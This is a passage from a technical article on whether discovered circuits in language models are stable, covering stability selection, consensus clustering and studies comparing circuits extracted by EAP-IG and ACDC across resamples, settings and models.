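The step that squares $q/p$ assumes that the two halves are independent, and prompts built from shared templates violate that assumption. If a researcher randomly splits 1,500 prompts from 15 templates, both halves contain all 15 templates. An edge that matters only for the wording of those templates will then be selected in nearly every half. As with the bootstrap, the researcher has to draw whole templates for the bound to cover new ones, which here means seven for each half with one left over. Each run then uses only seven templates, so fewer edges will reach a high frequency.

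Exchangeability fails for circuits too, because the procedure can be more likely to select one noise edge than another. Suppose two edges both have an average effect of zero, but the first has a standard deviation of 1.0 across prompts and the second has 0.1. On a half-sample of 100 independent prompts, their mean scores have standard errors of 0.1 and 0.01. If an edge needs an absolute score of 0.2 to enter the circuit, the first gets in about 5% of the time and the second almost never.

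A more basic difficulty is defining a "false" edge in a neural network. A noise variable in a regression has a true coefficient of zero, but hardly any edge in a network has an average effect of exactly zero, because replacing almost any activation with another changes the output at least slightly. If only edges with zero effect count as false, even a circuit containing every edge has almost no false ones, and the bound is true but uninformative. A researcher could instead call an edge false if its effect is below some minimum, say 0.01. But the procedure will pick edges with an effect of 0.009 far more often than edges with an effect of 0.0001, so exchangeability fails again.

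### Complementary pairs

Shah and Samworth (2018; first published in 2013), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions by changing the quantity they bound. Their version is called complementary pairs because it runs the base procedure on both halves of each random split. They recommend 50 splits, or 100 runs.

For each item $k$, let $p_k$ be the probability that the base procedure would pick it on a new dataset of half the original size. Shah and Samworth argue that a precise definition of signal and noise doesn't help in understanding the method. A wrapper around a base procedure can at best keep what that procedure tends to pick and discard what it seldom picks. They therefore call an item low-probability if $p_k$ is at most some value $\theta$, and prove that

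$$\mathbb{E}[\text{low-probability items kept}] \le \frac{\theta}{2t-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{low-probability items picked per run}]$$

The usual choice for $\theta$ is $q/p$, the average selection probability. The right-hand side is then at most $q^2/((2t-1)p)$, so the numbers in the table above still apply. They now bound the expected number of kept edges that the procedure would pick less often than average on new data. The examples still have to be independent draws, but the result holds for any base procedure and any number of splits, even one. The original theorem covers only the case in which the analyst runs the procedure on every possible half-sample.

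Each run selects 500 of 32,491 edges, so the average selection probability is 1.5%. At a threshold of 0.9, the final circuit contains, on average, less than 2% as many edges with below-average selection probability as a single run does. If a typical run includes 300 such edges, the final circuit should contain fewer than six on average.

This suits circuits because every edge has a definite $p_k$, however small its effect, once the researcher has fixed the discovery method and the source of prompts. But 1.5% is far below 90%, and an edge with a selection probability of 30% doesn't count as an error if it passes. A lemma in the same paper limits the probability that such an item passes to at most $p_k^2/(2t-1)$, which gives these limits at a threshold of 0.9.

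| Chance of selection on new half-size data | Chance of passing, at most |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 11% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 70% | 61% |

When two exactly tied edges compete for one place, each has a selection probability of 50%. Every selection frequency is equally likely for such edges, so each passes in about 10% of datasets, well below the 31% limit. Stability selection makes it less likely that an edge chosen by chance ends up in the circuit, but doesn't rule it out.

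These limits are worst cases, and mild assumptions tighten them a lot. One is that the share of splits in which both halves pick a given low-probability item has a single-peaked distribution. Under this assumption, with a threshold of 0.9 and 50 splits, the limit for 500 edges per run falls from 9.6 to 3.3, and a researcher who will accept one low-probability edge can keep about 274 edges per run instead of 161. Hofner, Boccuto and Göker (2018), in *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations*, report that the single-peak condition seems to hold generally in practice.

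A stronger condition on the shape, called r-concavity, lowers the bound further. Shah and Samworth tried it on 62 samples of colon tissue with 1,908 genes, to find genes that separate tumours from healthy tissue. They selected eight genes per run and set a limit of 0.5 low-probability genes. With the worst-case bound, they kept 1.1 genes on average, and the classifier built on those genes was wrong 21.7% of the time. With the r-concave bound, they kept 5.1 genes, and the error fell to 15.8%. In simulations by Castel and colleagues with a limit of two false selections, the r-concave bound gave thresholds of only 0.50 to 0.55. Very few false variables passed even these low thresholds, which suggests that thresholds like 0.7 or 0.8 are often stricter than necessary.

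### When interchangeable items split the vote

A high threshold can also remove something important. Suppose two attention heads do the same job, and the discovery method removes edges one at a time as long as the model still performs the task. Each run will keep one of the heads and remove the other. If 52 of 100 runs keep the first head and 48 keep the second, both fall below a threshold of 0.9. The final circuit then lacks a step that every run kept, and it may fail at the task.

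Shah and Samworth describe correlated variables as splitting the vote, and Faletto and Bien (2022) proved in *Cluster Stability Selection* that this happens with the lasso. In their setting, an unobserved variable drives the outcome, and the analyst sees two nearly perfect copies of it and a separate, slightly weaker variable. As the sample grows, the selection frequency of each copy tends to 1/2 and that of the weaker variable tends to 1, so stability selection ranks the weaker variable first. In a simulation with ten copies, many weak variables had higher selection frequencies than the copies, although any one copy would have predicted the outcome better. For most model sizes, stability selection predicted the outcome less well than the plain lasso.

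Their remedy is to sort the candidates into clusters and count a cluster as selected whenever the base procedure picks at least one of its members. The two heads would then have a joint frequency of 100%. Shah and Samworth's bounds still apply to any division into clusters that the analyst supplies, with $p$ and $q$ now counting clusters. Large clusters loosen the bounds, however. Pairing up all the edges of GPT-2 small would leave about 16,246 candidates, but a run that picks 500 edges would still pick close to 500 pairs, so the limit would double to about 19. It is better to group heads only when other evidence, such as similar attention patterns, suggests they are interchangeable.

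Grouping helps only if the base procedure finds one of the alternatives. EAP-IG scores each edge separately, without accounting for what the rest of the circuit already covers. If one head takes over whenever the other fails, patching either alone changes the output very little. Both heads may then score low on every half-sample, and no way of combining the selections across half-samples can recover them.

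Other remedies change the lasso itself. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* transforms the variables to remove their correlations before selection. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, weight the penalty by a correlation-adjusted ranking of how well each variable predicts the outcome. Neither method applies directly to edge attribution, which doesn't fit a regression.

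### Picking the wrong variable every time

Correlation can also cause the opposite error, in which the lasso keeps picking an irrelevant variable because it closely resembles several relevant ones. Resampling the examples doesn't help, because the resemblance is there in every half-sample. Hofner and colleagues see little harm in this, arguing that a variable the procedure picks more often than average is hard to regard as noise anyway.

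Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026), in *2D Stability Selection*, show where that argument fails. They simulated data with 1,000 candidate variables, including five relevant ones and an irrelevant one that was correlated with all five. Ordinary stability selection kept this irrelevant variable more often when it had more data, in 16.5% of datasets with 100 samples and 73% of datasets with 400. In a separate test, the number of false selections exceeded the bound that assumes exchangeability in 21 of 240 settings. Complementary pairs don't solve this, because their guarantee doesn't cover an item with a high selection probability.

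The method in the paper's title adds random noise to the variables at several strengths and keeps those with a high selection frequency, averaged across the strengths. With 400 samples, this cut the selection rate for the irrelevant variable from 73% to 5%. On average, the noise acts like an extra penalty on squared coefficients, so the researchers also tried adding that penalty directly, without noise, a method known as the elastic net. Inside stability selection, the elastic net kept the irrelevant variable in 2% of datasets and found exactly the right five variables in 79.5%, against 68% for the noise method, so for the lasso the penalty is enough without the noise.

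Attribution methods can also overestimate the same edge's effect on every half-sample. The elastic net can't correct this because EAP-IG has no coefficients to penalize. The researcher can instead patch each selected edge individually to measure its effect exactly, which is practical for a few hundred edges.

### Gene networks

Haury, Mordelet and colleagues (2012) used selection frequencies in *TIGRESS* to reconstruct networks in which an edge runs from a regulator gene to a gene it switches on or off. They regressed each target gene separately on all possible regulators. In each round they split the experiments into two random halves, rescaled the regulators by random factors, and ran a relative of the lasso that adds regulators one at a time. An edge's score depends on how often its regulator was among the first few added.

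The results depended on how many regulators counted as "the first few", so they averaged over that number. If a regulator enters first in 57% of runs and is among the first two in 81%, its score averaged over those two cutoffs is 0.69. The averaged score did better than the plain frequency at every setting they tried. Performance leveled off only after more than 5,000 runs, compared with the usual 100. Ranking hundreds of thousands of edges depends on finer differences in frequency than applying a single threshold does.

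In DREAM5, an open competition in 2010, an untuned version came second of 29 teams on a simulated network with 4,012 true edges, and third overall. It did much worse on real data, with an AUROC of 0.60 on the bacterium *E. coli* and 0.52 on yeast, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.78 on the simulated network. Settings tuned on the simulated network did not help on the real ones, where the other leading teams also did badly. Haury and colleagues suspect that real regulation is not linear, although their regression assumes it is.

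Many of the highest-ranked wrong edges on *E. coli* joined two genes that share a regulator. The expression levels of such genes rise and fall together, so one predicts the other well in nearly any half of the data. Some of these edges may be real ones that biologists have not yet confirmed, but the pattern fits a method that repeatedly selects pairs of genes that are correlated but don't regulate each other. Circuit researchers can test for this error by intervening on any edge in a model, whereas Haury and colleagues had only a fixed set of measurements.

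### The name without the guarantee

TIGRESS ranks edges and leaves the cut-off to the user, so it provides no limit on false edges and claims none. Castel and colleagues note that many analysts use stability selection similarly, choosing a threshold by hand to make their results more stable.

*RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026) describes a Python package that does this. It repeatedly resamples the data, marks the features whose importance is above the median in that run, and keeps those it marked in at least 70% of runs. This means it marks about half of the features each time. With 1,000 features, the original bound would allow 625 false selections, when at most 714 features can pass.

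Barnard says the package leaves out the error control because it does not always hold for methods outside the linear family. Shah and Samworth's worst-case bound holds for any base procedure, but it is useless here because the package picks so many features per run. A stricter rule, such as picking the top 20 of 1,000, would lower the limit to one at the same threshold. Readers can apply the same check to methods that vote over circuits from many runs if the reports give the number of candidates, the number of edges picked per run and the threshold, and if each run used an independent half of the data or one side of a random split.

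## What do consensus clustering and other cluster-stability methods add?

Selection frequencies describe edges one at a time, so they don't show which edges appear together. Suppose 100 reruns of a discovery method give 50 circuits with edges 1, 2 and 3 and 50 circuits with edges 4, 5 and 6. Each edge has a selection frequency of 50%, the same as we would expect if every run picked three of the six edges at random. A threshold of 60% would leave an empty circuit in both cases. In the two-group case, keeping the three edges with the highest average scores might give edges 1, 2 and 4, a circuit that no run produced. To distinguish the two groups from random picks, the researcher has to cluster whole circuits and check that the clusters are repeatable.

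A clustering algorithm sorts items into groups of similar ones without using labels. K-means starts from $K$ provisional centres, assigns every item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Hierarchical clustering starts with every item in its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups until $K$ remain. Both methods return $K$ groups even when the data has no real groups.

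### The consensus matrix

Monti, Tamayo and colleagues (2003) developed a check for this problem in *Consensus Clustering*. They wanted to find tumour subtypes from the activity of hundreds or thousands of genes, often with only a few dozen samples. Their method measures how often two tumours land in the same cluster when the set of tumours changes.

1. Draw 80% of the items at random, without replacement.
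2. Sort them into $K$ clusters with any clustering algorithm.
3. Record which pairs of items share a cluster.
4. Repeat these steps, typically 500 times.
5. Do all of this again for each value of $K$ under consideration.

The consensus of items $i$ and $j$ is then

$$M(i,j) = \frac{\text{runs in which } i \text{ and } j \text{ share a cluster}}{\text{runs that include both } i \text{ and } j}$$

Monti and colleagues preferred subsamples to the bootstrap because an algorithm may treat repeated copies of one tumour as a cluster.

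For example, suppose items A, B, C and D are at positions 0, 2, 5 and 9 on a line. We draw three at a time and split them into two clusters, so the two closest items go together.

| Items drawn | Positions | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0, 2, 5 | AB and C |
| A, B, D | 0, 2, 9 | AB and D |
| A, C, D | 0, 5, 9 | A and CD |
| B, C, D | 2, 5, 9 | BC and D |

Each pair occurs in two of the four draws. A and B share a cluster both times, so their consensus is 1. B and C share a cluster in only one of their two draws, as do C and D, so both pairs have a consensus of 0.5, and C is not consistently grouped with either B or D. The other three pairs have a consensus of 0. If the positions were 0, 1, 8 and 9 instead, AB and CD would each have a consensus of 1 and the other four pairs would have 0.

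A heat map of this matrix, with the members of each cluster side by side, shows stable clusters as solid blocks along the diagonal. Monti and colleagues also plot the cumulative distribution, the share of pairs with a consensus at or below each value. For the items at 0, 1, 8 and 9, the curve starts at 0.67 at a consensus of 0 and stays flat until it jumps to 1 at a consensus of 1. For the items at 0, 2, 5 and 9, it starts at 0.50, and the two ambiguous pairs raise it to 0.83 in the middle.

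The proposed rule for choosing $K$ is to take the largest value that still adds noticeably to the area under this curve. But the area always equals one minus the average consensus, so it is 0.67 in both examples, although only one of them has stable clusters. If an algorithm makes clusters of about equal size, every run puts roughly $1/K$ of the pairs together, whatever the data. The area is then about 0.50 for two clusters, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four and 0.80 for five. Its relative growth falls from 33% to 13% to 7%, so the area can easily seem to level off at three or four clusters. The rule makes more sense with hierarchical clustering, which often splits off single items once it has found the main groups, so the average consensus hardly changes after that.

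The method found four clusters in 103 tumours of four types. For 248 childhood leukaemias with six known subtypes, the area suggested five clusters, but the heat maps showed all six, plus a cluster containing a single outlier. The method found seven clusters in samples from 13 healthy tissues, with only a few samples of each. These tests were easier than a real search for subtypes, because Monti and colleagues first selected the genes that distinguished the known classes.

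### When stability points to the right number

Ben-Hur, Elisseeff and Guyon (2002), in *A stability based method for discovering structure in clustered data*, compare whole clusterings instead of pairs of items. They draw two overlapping subsamples, sort each into $K$ clusters and compare the results on the items that both subsamples contain. One of their similarity measures is the Jaccard index between the sets of item pairs that each clustering places in the same cluster. They make 100 comparisons for each $K$ and look at the whole distribution of similarities, because they had found that the average alone could leave out too much information.

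On artificial data with four groups, the similarities stayed close to 1 for two, three and four clusters and spread out at five. Because smaller values of $K$ can be just as stable, the method selects the largest $K$ before the similarities spread out. On 208 points scattered evenly through a cube, the similarities varied widely for every $K$, and the method correctly found no clusters.

The theory explains why a clustering can be stable with the wrong number of clusters. Most of it concerns k-means, as von Luxburg (2010) recounts in *Clustering Stability*. If k-means always found the best solution, then with enough data it would be stable for every $K$, unless two different solutions tied for best. Ties mostly come from symmetry. For example, three equal groups at the corners of an equilateral triangle can be split into two clusters in three equally good ways, so the result changes from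 sample to sample. If two of the groups move closer together, a split into two clusters becomes stable, although there are still three groups.

With limited data, stability also depends on where the boundaries between clusters run. A boundary through a crowded region shifts a little with each sample, so many items change clusters. Asking for too many clusters forces a boundary through a real group, which usually makes the result unstable. Ordinary k-means adds further instability because its result depends on the starting centres. If the data has two well-separated groups and k-means is asked for three clusters, about half the runs split the first group and half split the second.

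With too few clusters, the clustering can be stable or unstable. In one of von Luxburg's examples, k-means sorted three groups of equal size into two clusters the same way nearly every time, but became unstable when one group grew to 60% of the data. Instability is therefore fairly good evidence that $K$ is wrong, while stability is weak evidence that it is right. This holds only when the groups are compact and well separated and the number of clusters is closer to 10 than to 100, which seriously limits its use for clustering the thousands of features in an SAE.

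### Stable clusters in data that have none

Consensus clustering can also find stable clusters where none exist. In a simulation with about 300 samples spread evenly over a disk, consensus clustering with k-means produced a consensus matrix with clean blocks for two, three and four clusters, and the apparent stability was even higher at seven or eight. When the samples filled a square, four clusters looked especially stable, probably because the corners kept the cluster boundaries in place. Ben-Hur and colleagues' test on a cube correctly found no clusters, but they used hierarchical clustering, and a stability method that passes such a test with one algorithm may still fail with another.

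In a prominent study, The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US research programme, used consensus clustering to divide glioblastoma, a brain cancer, into four subtypes. But artificial data drawn from a single population, with the same correlations between genes, produce a heat map with four equally crisp blocks. The heat map is therefore poor evidence for the subtypes. They may well exist, though, because other measures find more structure in the real tumours than in the artificial data.

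The remedy is to compare the stability of the real data with a null distribution. The analyst generates many datasets without groups, runs the same procedure on each, and accepts the clusters only if the real data are more stable than nearly all of the artificial ones. The artificial data have to keep the correlations between variables, because correlations stretch the data in some directions, and an algorithm will tend to cut a long, thin cloud of points in the same place every time. The Bioconductor package *M3C* builds a simulated reference into consensus clustering.

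The proportion of ambiguous clustering is a better summary than the area under the curve. It is the share of pairs with an intermediate consensus, say between 0.1 and 0.9. This share is 2/6 for the items at 0, 2, 5 and 9 and zero for those at 0, 1, 8 and 9. In simulations with two to six known groups, choosing the $K$ with the lowest proportion found the right number of groups more often than six other methods did. Data without groups can also have a low proportion, so the null comparison is still necessary.

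A second dataset can appear to confirm clusters that aren't real. A common approach is to pick the genes that best separate the clusters in the first dataset and show that they form matching blocks in the second. Those genes are correlated with one another, so the blocks reappear even in artificial data without groups. Researchers could make the same mistake with circuits if they picked the edges that best separate two clusters and then looked for the same pattern in new circuits.

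### Families of circuits

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced circuits for single prompts and then clustered them. Their tracing method needs one run of the model per prompt. It starts from the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards, finding which earlier outputs made each attention head attend where it did. They applied it to indirect object identification, with 15 wordings and two orders of the names, and defined the distance between two circuits as one minus their Jaccard index.

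In GPT-2 small, hierarchical clustering gave two families that matched the order of the names. In one, the answer comes first ("Mary and John ... John gave"), and in the other it comes second ("John and Mary ... John gave"). The wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed more and smaller families, which followed the wording. The distance calculation did not use template labels, so this match is better evidence for the families than stability alone would be.

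One name mover head works in both GPT-2 families but receives different inputs in each. When the answer comes second, four earlier heads mark that name with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer comes first, the name mover relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues treat these labels as suggestive. They represent each family by the traced circuit with the smallest average distance to the others, which avoids an average that matches no prompt.

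Clustering circuits from resampled datasets would probably miss mechanisms that vary with the input, such as those that depend on name order. Resampling prompts barely changes the mix of name orders, so the resampled circuits all blend these mechanisms in similar ways. Separate groups among resampled circuits are more likely to come from near-ties, such as when either of two interchangeable heads could fill the same role. Finding mechanisms that vary with the input requires clustering results from single prompts.

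A circuit extracted from a mix of tasks can look like a good circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with entity binding, where the model must recall which object is in which box. They used EAP-IG to extract circuits from Llama-3.1-8B, each with 5% of the model's edges.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
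|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was large enough to hold both mechanisms. Of its edges, 15% occurred only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 28% in both. Faithfulness did not indicate that the circuit combined two mechanisms. A smaller circuit might have had to drop important edges from one or both.

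Rai and colleagues propose clustering prompts by their attribution scores and extracting one circuit per cluster. As a control, they split the prompts into random groups, since circuits from random groups also differ somewhat. When a dataset mixed different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, the clusters' circuits worked on their own task and mostly failed on the other, whereas circuits from random groups worked on both.

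The results within a single task were weaker. Across three models, Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. They counted a circuit as failing on another variant only if its shortfall exceeded a noise level estimated with the bootstrap. In seven pairs, neither variant's circuit worked on the other variant. Clustering separated the variants in all seven, and in four, different circuits clearly covered different variants. Random groups showed a boundary in two. In the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting. Rai and colleagues also had to supply the number of clusters for these datasets, because an automatic rule produced too many.

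Consensus clustering of circuits would also need null data, and the glioblastoma example shows why the simplest kind can mislead. Shuffling each edge separately across circuits preserves its selection frequency but removes the correlation between edges on the same path, which tend to enter a circuit together. Real circuits could therefore look clustered compared with shuffled ones even if they all came from one mechanism. Circuits from prompts of a single template would be a fairer baseline, if the model uses only one mechanism for that template.

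### Different structure, same computation

Circuits with genuinely different structures may still share a mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. The prompts differed only in how common their tokens were in the training data.

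Circuits for rare and common tokens contained different edges. But the edges specific to one frequency band also helped on the other bands, and a core shared by most bands kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the discovery algorithm selects among redundant paths, and that small differences between inputs affect which ones it selects. To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, they trained small models to follow two different rules, and the tests found differences in both structure and function. Anyone who finds two families of circuits should therefore run each family's circuit on the other's prompts before claiming two mechanisms.

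*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) uses k-means to sort the attention heads of two protein language models into three groups. A plot of cluster compactness suggested three groups for both models, a second measure behaved differently in each, and the researchers chose three after inspecting the groups. Since a model's heads are a complete set and not a sample from a larger one, it would be better for a stability test to resample the inputs used to measure each head than to resample the heads. Monti and colleagues suggested a similar variant for tumours, which resamples the genes and keeps all the tumours.

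A group of attention heads can pass a null test and still fail an intervention test. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports a group that differed clearly from random partitions. If those heads carried out a useful computation together, disabling them should have made the model's predictions worse. Instead, the predictions improved, especially on inputs outside the category in which the group had appeared.

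## How much do discovered circuits change, and does it matter?

Two research groups have measured how much circuits extracted from the same model differ, and they reach different conclusions. Méloux and colleagues found that small changes to the prompts or settings often produce a substantially different set of edges, and they warn that a circuit from a single dataset may be an artefact of that dataset. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found large differences, but the circuits mostly worked about as well on each other's prompts as on their own. They conclude that different edges are not enough to show a different mechanism.

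The two results are compatible. Instability undermines the claim that a model relies on one particular edge, but it is less of a problem for a claim about what the model computes, provided the varying circuits reproduce the model's behaviour.

### Three ways to change the prompts

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The three tasks were indirect object identification, greater-than and subject-verb agreement. In greater-than, the model has to complete "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year. In subject-verb agreement, it is given "The" and a singular or plural noun and has to choose the matching verb form. They extracted circuits from bootstrap resamples of a fixed dataset, from newly generated datasets and from paraphrased prompts.

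Their selection rule starts with the 30 edges that have the largest absolute scores and adds more, up to 2,000, until the selection contains a path from the model's input to its output. Many of the final circuits have fewer than 30 edges, presumably because the procedure discards edges that lie on no complete path. Losing one edge can therefore remove others. Suppose a seven-edge circuit includes a chain of three edges, and the weakest of the three is no longer selected. The other two no longer lie on a complete path, so all three disappear. The Jaccard index between the old and new circuits is 4/7, or 0.57, although only one edge changed its rank.

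The table below gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits ("overlap") and the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's. It covers eight task-model pairs and excludes GPT-2 small on greater-than.

| Task | Model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new data | Error, bootstrap | Error, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
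| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Indirect object | Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Greater-than | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-than | Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Verb agreement | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
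| Verb agreement | Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Average | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.440 | 0.300 |

Paraphrasing gave an average overlap of 0.799 and error of 0.150, excluding verb agreement, for which the researchers made no paraphrases. On the five remaining pairs, new data gave an overlap of 0.75 and an error of 0.16, so most of paraphrasing's apparent advantage in accuracy comes from leaving out verb agreement, the task with the worst circuits.

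Of the eight pairs, only GPT-2 small on verb agreement passes the tentative threshold of 0.8 under the bootstrap, and its circuit has a single edge. Two one-edge circuits either match exactly or not at all, so the perfect score is little evidence of how the method behaves on circuits with more structure.

Some of the variation comes from the scores, which are noisier under EAP than under exact patching. EAP also tends to underestimate the effects, and it shrinks their averages more than their spread, so the signal is weaker relative to the noise even before selection.

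### Why the bootstrap looks harsher than new data

It is odd that resampling one dataset should change circuits more than generating entirely new ones. If an edge's score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across prompts, the difference between its averages on two independent datasets of size $n$ has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}$$

Two bootstrap resamples of one dataset differ by about the same amount. Resampling alone therefore shouldn't lower the overlap from 0.790 to 0.561.

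The more likely explanation is that the two columns come from different prompts. For indirect object identification, Méloux and colleagues used a fixed dataset from Hanna and colleagues and a generator from Wang and colleagues. The bootstrap redraws prompts from the fixed dataset, whereas new datasets have to come from the generator. The errors fit this explanation, because they were already high on the original dataset and resampling barely changed them. The Llama circuit had an error of 0.65 on the original dataset, and its average error was 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 on new data. For the instruction-tuned model, the three errors were 0.69, 0.69 and 0.22.

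Verb agreement is a useful comparison because a single generator supplied its prompts. For this task, the errors barely differ between the columns, and the gap in overlap is smaller, at 0.66 versus 0.80 for one Llama model and 0.69 versus 0.77 for the other. Dataset size could explain some of the remaining gap. If the generated datasets were larger than the fixed one, their average scores would be more precise, but Méloux and colleagues do not report the sizes.

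They interpret the low bootstrap overlap as a sign that EAP-IG is particularly vulnerable to resampling, but the comparison with new data doesn't support this. The figure of 0.561 is still a fair warning to anyone who extracts a circuit from those fixed datasets, which other researchers also use.

### Are unstable circuits just bad circuits?

In some cases, changing the settings had an even larger effect than changing the prompts. The next table shows seven circuits for indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, all found using the same data. The scoring variants differ in where they measure the slope of the loss. One version of EAP-IG blends the two inputs, another blends the internal activations, and "clean-corrupted" uses only the two endpoints. The replacement is the activation that edges outside the circuit carry.

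| Scoring variant | Scores combined by | Replacement | Edges | Error | Similarity to median circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | sum | counterfactual | 3 | 0.69 | 0.286 |
| EAP-IG, activations | sum | counterfactual | 12 | 0.69 | 0.125 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | median | counterfactual | 6 | 0.69 | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | mean | 7 | 0.72 | 0.182 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | mean at same position | 6 | 0.82 | 1.000 |
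| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | counterfactual | 7 | 0.69 | 0.182 |
| Clean-corrupted | sum | counterfactual | 9 | 0.69 | 0.071 |

The lowest similarity, 0.071, is between a nine-edge circuit and the six-edge median circuit, which share one of their 14 distinct edges. Across all three tasks, this model's circuits had errors ranging from 0.19 to 0.82.

The five circuits with counterfactual replacements have the same error, 0.69, although four of them share only one or two edges with the fifth. A shared edge may account for all of their performance. Alternatively, none of the circuits may reproduce much of the model's behavior, in which case 0.69 would be close to the error with every edge ablated. Measuring that error would help distinguish these explanations.

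The base Llama model gives some support to the second explanation. One setting produced a seven-edge circuit with an error of 0.65, and another produced a 448-edge circuit with an error of 0.59. Given these sizes, the Jaccard index of 0.016 implies that the large circuit contains all seven edges of the small one. Adding 441 edges reduced the error by only six percentage points. The pair is also an extreme case of a size difference lowering the Jaccard index, which is near zero even though one circuit contains the other.

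Two settings in the table produced the same circuit, but its error was 0.69 under one and 0.82 under the other. A circuit's error depends partly on which replacement activations the researcher chooses for everything outside it.

Poor agreement with the full model can't explain all the instability, however. On verb agreement, the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on at least three quarters of prompts, yet their bootstrap overlap was 0.66 to 0.69. On greater-than, they disagreed on only about a fifth of prompts, but their overlap was 0.33 to 0.42. If poor agreement with the model were the main cause, the greater-than circuits should have had the higher overlap.

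GPT-2 small on indirect object identification is probably the most informative of the eight pairs, because its circuits have around 20 edges and an average error of only 0.11. Their overlap under the bootstrap is 0.67, the same as for two 20-edge circuits that share 16 edges. That is considerable agreement, but a paper that listed all 20 edges as "the circuit" would include several that EAP-IG might not select on another sample of the same prompts. The overlaps also cluster around several values, so EAP-IG may be finding a few distinct circuits. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once in GPT-2 small, they found 464 different edges across 330 circuits, and only seven of those edges appeared in more than 70% of the circuits.

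In another experiment on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues replaced the counterfactual input with noise added to the internal representations of the words. More noise generally made the circuits less accurate and less similar to one another. Above an amplitude of 0.5, however, the circuits became more similar again, even though they reproduced the model poorly. Relative variation peaked at an amplitude of about 0.2, where the error was still fairly low, and they suggest that level as a first stress test for GPT-2 small. Other models represent words on different scales, so the same amplitude may not suit them.

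### Different edges, similar accuracy

Bayat Makou and colleagues were more careful to start from circuits that work. They mainly used ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which tests edges one at a time by replacing each edge's activation with its counterfactual activation. It permanently removes the edge if the output changes by less than a threshold. Later decisions depend on earlier ones, so if two edges are interchangeable, the order of testing can determine which one is kept.

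Their main task was copying. Each prompt consisted of five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again, after which the model had to reproduce the target. The counterfactual prompts had random words in place of the repeated five. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, defined by how common the words were in the training data. A fifth condition mixed the bands. With three independently generated datasets per condition and five Pythia models, there were 75 circuits.

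Word frequency shouldn't change the task, unlike the order of the names in Franco and colleagues' prompt families. The table compares circuit overlap within and between conditions, and gives each circuit's accuracy on held-out prompts from its own condition and the others.

| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
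| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from the same condition overlap slightly more than circuits from different conditions. The difference is statistically reliable in all five models but never more than 0.032, far smaller than the differences between repeated extractions from a single condition. Someone who extracted one circuit from rare words and one from common words could easily mistake extraction noise for specialization. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three extractions from a condition, yet a circuit's accuracy stayed almost the same when it was tested on another dataset from its condition.

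Overlap generally falls as models grow, which matches the difference between GPT-2 small and the Llama models. Using fewer prompts on larger models may contribute to this drop, because memory limits reduced the number ACDC used from 256 for the smallest model to 64 for the largest. But it is probably not the only cause. On a second task, verb agreement with a distracting noun (as in "The curtains near the scaffold"), ACDC used 128 prompts for every model, and overlap within a condition still fell from 0.91 in the smallest model to 0.59 in the largest.

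The average accuracies don't show a substantial asymmetry in Pythia-1.4B. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Circuits extracted from the rarer bands scored about 83% on their own prompts, so circuits from more common words were roughly 11 points less accurate there. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, because the circuits from rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. On verb agreement, where circuits from rarer words are not consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. This makes a separate mechanism for rare words unlikely, but the choice of circuit still matters for explaining the model's behaviour on rare words.

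### A shared core

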